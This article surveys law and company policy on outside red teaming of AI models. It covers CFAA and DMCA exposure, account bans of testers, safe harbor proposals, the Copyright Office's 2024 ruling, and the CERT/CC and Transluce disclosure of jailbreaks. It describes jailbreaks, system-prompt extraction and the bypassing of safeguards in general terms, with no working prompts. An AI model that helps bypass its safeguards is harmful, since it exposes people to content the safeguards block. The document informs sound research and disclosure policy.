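# Safe harbor for AI red teaming: the law, company terms and the disclosure of jailbreaks

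## What the law and company terms said about jailbreak testing before 2024

A safe harbor for AI red teaming is a promise by an AI company not to punish outsiders who test its models in good faith. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker would. With chatbots and image generators, much of this work is looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so that it produces material its maker meant it to refuse. Outsiders often test publicly available models without asking first, which usually breaks the contract they accepted when they opened an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues described this conflict and asked companies to promise not to sue such testers and not to suspend their accounts.

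Companies test their own models, and some invite outside experts to help before a release. But a company's own team is small compared with the public that will use the product, and testers whom a company picks have a reason to stay on good terms with it. By early 2024, uninvited researchers had found a wide range of jailbreaks, flaws in image generators, and ways to strip out safeguards through the companies' own customization tools. These researchers depended on the companies more than earlier critics of technology had, because a chatbot's answers are private and a researcher generally needs an account to get any. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public.

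A company's usage policy lists what people may and may not use its AI for. Under the terms of service, which are the company's contract with the user, the company can close the account of someone who breaches the policy or take them to court. Usage policies generally prohibit more than the law does, and several companies explicitly banned jailbreaks or "adversarial testing". Someone who gets a model to write hate speech in order to report the flaw therefore breaks the same clause as someone who wants the hate speech.

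### Legal exposure in the United States

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. A company would have to show an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss, and the first two are rarely in doubt when a tester has clicked "accept" and then published the forbidden output. Loss is harder to show, since a few hundred prompts cost a company very little. Some companies still addressed financial losses in their terms. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Usually, though, a company doesn't need to sue, because its terms let it close the account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

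The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, poses a greater legal risk to testers. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) applies the statute's elements to people who type prompts. Under the central provision, a claimant must show that the user intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded their authorization, and thereby obtained information. Any computer connected to the internet qualifies. A company that sues over a loss must also show that it lost at least $5,000.

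Nearly everything then depends on authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in exchange for money had not exceeded authorized access, because the database was open to him and he had only broken a rule about its use. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down. The gate is open to a person with a ChatGPT account, so on this reading a jailbreak only breaks a rule about use.

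Albert and colleagues doubt that testers can rely on this. The Court described files, folders and databases as "areas" of a computer that may be closed to a user, but it is unclear what the areas of a language model are. If the prompt box is one area and the model behind it another, a prompt that draws out confidential training data might cross from one to the other. Some passages in the judgment suggest that a violator must enter a forbidden area, which a person typing into the prompt box never does. Albert and colleagues compare this person to a thief who talks a householder into revealing a secret through a closed door. Other passages suggest that obtaining off-limits information is enough, however one gets it. Albert and colleagues conclude that liability is plausible but far from certain.

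Kilovaty (2024), a law professor at the University of Arkansas, takes a stricter view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. Kilovaty argues that content restrictions are code, that code can be a gate, and that a user who deliberately gets around it has gained access without authorization. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field to reach restricted records. The comparison fits a prompt that extracts stored secrets fairly well, but it fits an ordinary jailbreak badly, because the model generates the forbidden text in response to the prompt rather than retrieving it from a restricted area. Kilovaty replies that the difference matters little, but concedes that courts would struggle to decide whether a model's restrictions are a real barrier or a "speed bump".

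The CFAA also penalizes damage to a computer, but Albert and colleagues think a damage claim is unlikely to succeed where prompts only retrieve information. A ban may put a tester at greater legal risk, because returning under a new account after being banned looks much more like access without authorization.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is the hardest of these laws to apply to typing prompts. A claimant must show that the tester circumvented a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The section had hampered conventional security research enough that researchers sought and won an exemption, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute post by several of the safe harbor authors. In 2023, when a petitioner asked the US Copyright Office for a similar exemption for research on AI bias, it was unclear whether a chatbot's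 safeguards counted as a technological measure under the section. In October 2024, the Office concluded that jailbreak prompts do not by themselves violate the section, and neither does opening a new account after a ban, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*.

A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors, so testers can still face criminal charges. Many violations of the CFAA are crimes, as are willful violations of Section 1201 for commercial advantage or private gain. Some jurisdictions also make it a crime to knowingly generate certain material, whatever the purpose, which is a particular risk for people who test image and video generators.

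Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security research. The CFAA section of its manual for prosecutors, *9-48.000*, defines this as access solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. A prosecutor could fairly say that testing a chatbot for racist answers is not security research, because that fault does not let an intruder in. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to cover the work they wanted to protect. Jailbreaking comes closer to security research because it defeats a protective measure, but the policy does not mention AI.

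Another part of the same policy probably offers more protection to people who test for bias. It bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public. That protection weakens once the company expressly revokes permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands. Defendants also cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can withdraw it. As Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* pointed out, the policy does not affect civil claims, so an AI company could still sue.

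### What seven companies allowed

Because the law was so unsettled, a tester's position depended heavily on each company's written policies. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. Among other things, they looked for bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), any legal safe harbor, and a way to appeal when the company acted against an account.

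| Company and system | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Yes | Partial: security, and from January 2024 academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | None | None found |
| Anthropic (Claude 2) | No | Partial: security only | None found |
| Inflection (Inflection-1) | No | None | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Yes | Partial: security and privacy only | None found |
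| Midjourney (version 6) | No | None | Yes |
| Cohere (Command) | No | Partial: policy allows adversarial testing if the tester reports the results | None found |

The paper's text also lists a bounty for Anthropic, but its table does not. The larger finding is that the safe harbors were narrow. Most gave some protection to researchers who found conventional security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts, but none to those who got the same company's chatbot to produce misinformation. OpenAI's was the broadest, and the company had widened it only after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere gave permission but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

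Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass the company, because the company decides whether the promise applies.

### Suspensions and their effect on research

Longpre and colleagues could point to suspended accounts, rather than lawsuits, as the harm to researchers. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can count the cases or check what the account holders had done. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

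The paper does describe one case, that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist who became one of its co-authors. In December 2023 Southen found that Midjourney's new version would produce near copies of shots from well-known films. He needed no jailbreak, only short prompts that named a film. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to *An artist fights back*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the next day. Marcus then joined Southen for two weeks of further tests, in which the generator produced recognizable characters even when the prompts named neither the character nor the film.

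Southen had to open new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney closed those too, without refunding the subscriptions. According to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*, Southen counted three bans, at a cost of nearly $300, the first within eight hours of posting the results. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms threatening users who tried to violate others' intellectual property with "penalties including legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen interpreted the bans as an attempt to suppress their findings. They inferred this from the timing, since Midjourney gave Southen no reason for the bans. Southen thought the new wording served to shift blame for infringing images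 onto users. The clause covers this kind of test, because showing that a model reproduces protected images requires getting it to reproduce some.

In a second named case at Midjourney, the company banned Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, shortly after Boucher drew attention to nude images that its generator produced from innocent prompts, according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*.

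Longpre and colleagues argue that the risk of a ban may put many people off such research entirely, since a banned researcher also loses the account for every other project. Some people wait for others to go first and then copy whatever seemed to be tolerated. Some share their findings only with close contacts. Others choose milder problems, testing text when images would be more revealing. These observations come from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, whom they call an imperfect sample. The sample leaves out everyone whom the risk had already put off, which could make the problem look smaller than it is, but it also consists of people who wanted the rules changed.

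The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, quoted one technical paper on jailbreaks in which the researchers said they had run only a small experiment because of limits on how many requests they could send and the risk of suspension after repeated attempts.

### The "hacking" accusation against the *New York Times*

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles nearly word for word. It had obtained them by prompting the chatbot with the first few words or sentences of a story. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The newspaper's lead counsel answered that the newspaper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look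 for evidence" of copying.

OpenAI made the accusation as part of its defense, not as a claim under the CFAA. It alarmed researchers because a leading developer had described a breach of its terms as hacking just as the output became evidence against the company.

*Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (Allyn, 2025) reported that on March 26, 2025 Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the *Times*'s suit but let the main copyright claims proceed. Stein's written opinion followed on April 4. According to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025), the hundreds of pages of sample outputs from the *Times* helped defeat OpenAI's motion to dismiss the claim that it had contributed to infringement by its users. The reported rulings concern copyright, trademark and unfair competition, and leave open whether the kind of prompting that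 produced those outputs could count as unauthorized access.

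## The March 2024 safe harbor proposal and the first official answers

On March 5, 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors published their paper alongside an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. Most of the authors worked at universities, including MIT, Princeton and Stanford. A few came from nonprofits, and Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, had no institutional affiliation. The Knight First Amendment Institute post announcing the letter described the signatories as researchers, practitioners and advocates from several disciplines. The Hacking Policy Council later told the US Copyright Office that the large number of signatories pointed to a widespread chilling effect. However, the number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers had dropped a study, because people could sign simply to support changing the rules.

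In the March 2024 proposal, a legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. Both would cover every kind of output that a usage policy forbids, as well as conventional security flaws.

The March 2024 proposal drew on two precedents. The first is the vulnerability disclosure policy, which many software companies publish to tell outside hackers what they may test and how to report a flaw. These policies often promise not to sue those who comply. The second is a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for a safe harbor for research on social media, where platforms had responded to critical studies with suspensions and cease-and-desist letters. The comparison with social media is limited because a red teamer makes the AI model produce forbidden material, which looks just like abuse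 to the company.

### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would neither bring nor threaten legal action against anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues drafted four specific undertakings:

- The company will make no DMCA claim over the circumvention of its technical protections.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
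- It will waive any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The commitment on the CFAA probably matters most, because it means the researcher's access counts as authorized. The last commitment is weaker than the word "indemnifying" in the paper's abstract implies. The draft terms require the company only to speak up for the researcher, and they don't mention legal costs or damages.

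The technical safe harbor has looser wording. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would not limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricted, and reinstate researchers it wrongly penalized.

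In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, and would avoid invading privacy, disrupting the service or destroying data. Researchers who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Details that would be illegal to publish would stay confidential.

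The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company does not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time. Under this condition, a researcher could defend the work in court if necessary. The company would still write the disclosure policy, however, and could narrow the protection by declaring a product out of scope or setting a long embargo.

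### Telling researchers from abusers

The technical promise is harder to carry out, because a researcher and an abuser may type the same prompt. One solution is for companies to let universities, government bodies or nonprofits review researchers in advance and decide who gets access. Each organization would have its own API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

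Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which AI developers already gave researchers free credits. They worried that companies would accept only a few partners and exclude critical ones, so they wanted the program to help choose the network.

Companies unwilling to give up that much control could instead offer independent review after a suspension. They would publish their criteria and the outcomes of appeals, and ideally someone outside the company would hear the appeals.

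An appendix to the paper combines the two. Researchers would register a project beforehand, giving their affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the company's systems later flagged the account, staff would look for a matching registration, and the company could suspend the account if there was none. If the project was registered, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations fitted the declared topics, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing too early. A company that still had concerns could suspend the account and give its reasons to the institution. The researcher could then appeal, with a suggested time limit of 30 days.

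This design would have done little for Southen, who had no institution to vouch for him. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle, which the authors took from Abdo and colleagues, that protection should depend on how people behave, not who they are. They proposed adding nonprofits with a record of trusted research to the list of institutions, but an artist or journalist working alone would still have to find an institution willing to take responsibility.

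### An example: copied artwork

Suppose a university researcher suspects that an image generator reproduces living artists' work. She registers the project, enters several hundred prompts and gets dozens of near copies. She reports them to the company, whose automated systems then suspend her account.

With only the legal safe harbor, the company could not sue her for breaking its terms or bring a claim under the CFAA or the DMCA, but she would still be locked out and her study would end. The technical safe harbor would let her appeal to regain access. Staff would compare the flagged prompts with her registration, and the company could not refuse to reinstate her because the results were embarrassing. An appeal might take a month, during which the company could change the model and make her results impossible to repeat. The draft terms do not mention refunds.

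Neither promise would bind anyone else. An artist could still sue her for reproducing a picture in her paper, and the company would only have to make known that her research was in good faith. The 90-day embargo also suits this case badly, because it mainly delays the news for the artists, who have reasons to want it early. An embargo makes sense when strangers could exploit a flaw before the company fixes it.

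### Objections to the proposal

Abusers might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the claim would gain them nothing, because a court or reviewer would later judge their conduct and deny protection to anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure policy. This works well for lawsuits, because a company can sue once it knows the facts. It works less well for account suspensions, because an abuser will have the forbidden output before anyone reviews the case. The technical safe harbor therefore needs some check in advance, which brings back the problem of people without institutional affiliations.

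Companies also cannot tell researchers from malicious users in real time. The authors concede that this is the main difficulty, and their scheme avoids it by leaving the automated systems running and checking registrations only after an account has been flagged. Legitimate researchers would therefore still face suspensions, and someone would have to read the forms. The authors expect outside institutions to do much of that work in exchange for access, but they do not estimate how much there would be. They also argue that the existing rules favor abusers, because the threat of a ban discourages researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users already exploit.

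The promises are voluntary, so a company can decline to make them or withdraw them later. The authors rely on public pressure to address this, which they think would grow if companies had to publish how they decide appeals. Since no company can shield a researcher from prosecution, they also recommend that governments issue guidelines or, where a guarantee is necessary, pass laws.

The paper also raises some further doubts about its own proposal. Opening models to more outsiders makes it harder to ensure that all of them follow the disclosure rules, which would worry companies with trade secrets and sensitive data to protect. The terms assume US law and might not suit other countries. The paper also calls for "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and more empirical study of the proposal's effect on misuse. The Copyright Office provided some of that engagement later in 2024, when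 it examined the researchers' evidence and found it thin.

### OpenAI's early change

In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues were unsure which activities this covered. They had emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research and had received no reply. The word "academic" also leaves it unclear whether independent testers are covered.

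### The request for a DMCA exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201 of the DMCA on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the bug bounty company HackerOne and others asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics, including Longpre and Kevin Klyman, another of the paper's lead authors, joined them.

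According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters thought three barriers might count as technological protection measures: account requirements, limits on how many requests a user can send, and the safeguards that block forbidden output. They also argued that the research was fair use, and that researchers' fear of liability under Section 1201 added to their fear of losing an account.

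The opponents included an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group filing as Joint Creators. They objected that the proposed wording could cover disc players with AI features or, as the lawyer for Joint Creators put it, "any computer under the sun". They also said supporters had not shown which protection measures they needed to circumvent. They argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

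The Justice Department partly supported the researchers. Two days before the April 2024 hearing on the petition, the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI. Karpan (2024), in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, described the department as showing "some support" for the proposal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which favored an exemption, went further, saying the department had called for specific legal protections.

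In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that Section 1201 was not what hindered it. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Perlmutter considered each of the three barriers. A login page controls access, but most district courts have held that entering valid credentials does not circumvent it, even without permission to use them. Someone who opens a new account after a ban has valid credentials. Limits on requests only make users wait, and OpenAI's own documentation recommends one of the supposed ways around them, which is to wait longer between requests.

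A safeguard falls under the section only if a user ordinarily needs to apply some information or process, such as a password, to gain access. A chatbot's safeguards don't require this, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass them. Perlmutter also found no sign that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. Bans and other consequences of a jailbreak come from the company's reading of its own terms.

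The evidence of harm did not persuade Perlmutter either. Supporters could not name a study that anyone had abandoned because of Section 1201. Southen had finished the work despite the bans, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a claim under the section. The record also contained many published jailbreak studies of commercial chatbots whose authors had apparently faced no trouble. This criticism also applies to part of the case for a safe harbor, because Longpre and colleagues had cited Section 1201 as a real risk to AI researchers. It does little to weaken their account of suspensions. Perlmutter quoted their statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions as a reason why an exemption would not help.

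The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, disagreed and supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and request limits, but not about every jailbreak. Many chatbots have a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the company, and the agency thought that using a jailbreak to extract those instructions does circumvent a protection measure. The case for liability is stronger here than for an ordinary jailbreak, because the text already exists and the model's training is meant to keep it from users. Perlmutter still thought a violation unlikely on the evidence submitted.

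Perlmutter also warned that an exemption could imply that research outside its wording was illegal when it probably was not. Researchers did not get an exemption, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that anyone threatened with a Section 1201 suit over these techniques could now cite the Office's reasoning. The decision does not affect the CFAA, but it makes the first of the four undertakings in the legal safe harbor less valuable, since a company that promises not to bring a DMCA claim over a jailbreak is giving up a claim it would probably lose.

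Petitions for the next round were due in August 2026, and supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office has sorted the petitions into ten classes but does not indicate in its overview whether any concerns AI research. The Register also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the exemption for conventional security research is likely to continue until October 2030.

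### Microsoft's suit over resold access

While the Copyright Office was finding little evidence of legal threats against researchers, Microsoft was preparing to sue people who had bypassed its safeguards for purposes other than research. It filed the case under seal in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft initially sued ten unidentified people, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

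Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the alleged scheme. Members of the network collected customers' leaked login credentials from public sites and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft said it was suing on "various causes of action" over violations of US law and its own policies, but its announcement did not name the statutes. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. By late February 2025 the company was also preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

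No version of the proposed safe harbor would cover this conduct, because the defendants allegedly entered other people's accounts, sold what they found and reported nothing. Authorization is also a much easier question when credentials are stolen than when a researcher logs in to their own account. But Microsoft complained that the network broke the terms of use and made "deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards", both of which jailbreak researchers do as well.

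## Account bans, company terms and the reporting of jailbreaks, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, a year after the safe harbor proposal, Longpre and 33 co-authors published a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It concerned what happens after a researcher finds a flaw and must decide what to report and to whom. Longpre and Appel wrote in their summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that many researchers never report the flaws they find, while others tell one developer but not the other companies affected.

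The 34 authors designed a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. A researcher would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the company policy it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the researcher would also report how often it appears across relevant prompts. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one screenshot shows only that a failure is possible.

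They also drafted legal language for companies to adopt. A company would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a tester had broken them. This is better for researchers than the 2024 clauses that let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, but a promise about legal action does not cover account suspensions.

The paper also proposed that companies run "flaw bounties", which extend bug bounties from security faults to safety and trustworthiness, and let testers report anonymously and track their reports. Many companies offered only an email address for reports. The paper called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to every developer, data provider or host that needed to act. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, backed the paper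 on HackerOne's behalf. HackerOne had taken part in an earlier workshop on the subject, and it stands to benefit because Longpre and Appel recommend platforms like it for running the reporting systems.

### Why software disclosure norms fit jailbreaks badly

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after an agreed time. Presenters of a tutorial at ACL (2025), a leading conference on language processing, said that the usual wait is 30 to 90 days and that ACL venues had required coordinated disclosure since April 2025. A researcher who wants to publish a jailbreak at one of these venues must therefore tell the company about prompts that probably broke its terms.

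A jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If a researcher reports it to only one company and publishes it after that company's fix, anyone can use it on the other companies' models. A conventional bug, by contrast, usually sits in one company's code, and publishing it does little harm once customers have installed the patch.

It is also hard to tell when a company has fixed a jailbreak. The ACL presenters pointed out that an attack's success depends on the request it is used with, so one that fails to produce hate speech may still produce something else. A company can block the reported example and leave the method working for other requests.

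Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier, because reusing one may take no more skill than pasting text into a chatbot. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both have found universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

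Secrecy makes much less sense for other faults. Criminals gain little from learning that a chatbot flatters its users or gives poor mental health advice, but users who knew could choose another product.

### Transluce's policy and the CERT/CC notice

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built its rules around this difference. In Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which dates from August 2026, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

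- People widely agree that it is undesirable, and it is clearly defined.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningfully from it.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most of these are conventional security flaws, but Transluce includes a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that unlock biological or offensive cyber capabilities. It will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. It may also warn other companies whose systems could share the weakness.

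Transluce classifies nearly everything else as a behavioral flaw, including manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to give notice, based on whether the developer can fix the flaw and is likely to do so in time, and whether silence in the meantime would help or harm the public. This approach would suit the earlier example of copied artwork.

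The third condition can be difficult to apply to open-weight models. Users have already downloaded the model files and nobody can recall them, so a universal jailbreak may have no feasible fix. An exception therefore lets Transluce withhold details likely to do more harm than good. Another exception gives companies a reason to protect researchers, because it lets Transluce skip advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Binding agreements override the policy, so a company that gives Transluce special access under a non-disclosure agreement can still restrict what Transluce publishes.

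CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed vulnerability reports to software vendors since 1988. In April 2025 it applied the same procedure to jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two methods in general terms and credited the two people who had reported them. One method, which its finder called Inception, worked on eight companies' services, and the other worked on seven of the eight.

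CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published its notice on April 25. Most of the companies therefore had 50 days before publication, but X had only 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. DeepSeek sent a statement calling the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC, which cannot require companies to respond, recorded that it had received no statement from the other six.

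CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but warned that the risk was greater because they worked on so many systems. A company assessing a report about its own model might easily miss that wider risk.

After the 2025 paper appeared, Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team planned a prototype website for submitting flaws and was talking to partners about piloting the coordination center. The website became FLARE-AI, an open-source system that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released on July 1, 2026. It is designed to send one report to everyone who needs to see it. At the launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

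CERT/CC is one of the destinations for these reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review reports and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an identifier in the software industry's catalog of vulnerabilities. This should make it harder for a single company to lose or ignore a report, but the reporter may still lose an account under that company's terms of service.

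### What companies forbid and where they take reports

Some company terms have become more explicit since 2024. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that X's terms from January 15, 2026 expressly forbid jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls. X can close the account of anyone who breaks this rule. Shortly before the change, Reddit shut a ChatGPT jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members for breaking Reddit's rule against interfering with the site. The forum served all kinds of users, so its closure is weak evidence of how Reddit would treat a researcher.

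Intermediaries also enforce the developers' terms. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. Its *Red Teaming* tells customers that they need prior approval for adversarial tests, because most developers' terms do not support them. Applicants must describe their project, the models, the types of technique and the timeline, and usually wait five business days. Approval lets OpenRouter coordinate with the developers to keep the account from being flagged. Customers who test without approval risk a ban from a model's provider or from the whole platform. The application resembles the project registration that Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024, but their scheme included a right of appeal, whereas OpenRouter grants approval at its own discretion.

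Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the routes that the main developers offered for reporting a jailbreak in August 2026.

| Company | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Testers must win acceptance and sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same weapons; separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Acceptance and an NDA for the bounty; cyber channel open to all, unpaid, no NDA |
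| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Bounty excludes "model issues" |

A company can accept reports of jailbreaks without promising not to act against the people who submit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbors may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. That was also the main gap in 2024.

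Google says it made the exclusion because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be true, because blocking a known technique is easier than making a model resist unknown ones. Google's argument also weakens the case for secrecy, since an embargo achieves less if the fix is years away.

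Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative reporting channels. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment. On the legal form, the user explains why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method, which a company would need to know to fix a universal jailbreak.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI at the address it gave for model issues. The report included screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a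 bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but it is not evidence of why xAI didn't respond further. An understaffed inbox could also explain the silence.

### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic in early 2024. The company now publishes the number of appeals it receives. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For July to December 2025, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans.

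| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled, while the rate of appeals stayed at about 3.5 for every hundred bans. The higher success rate might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people or that its reviewers became more lenient, but the totals don't show which.

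The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. They do not count researchers separately, and Anthropic does not break down the successful appeals by reason. The figures do show that an appeal is worth making, but not how long a decision takes or whether good-faith testing counts as a defense, both of which matter to a researcher in the middle of a study.

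### Confidentiality and self-grading

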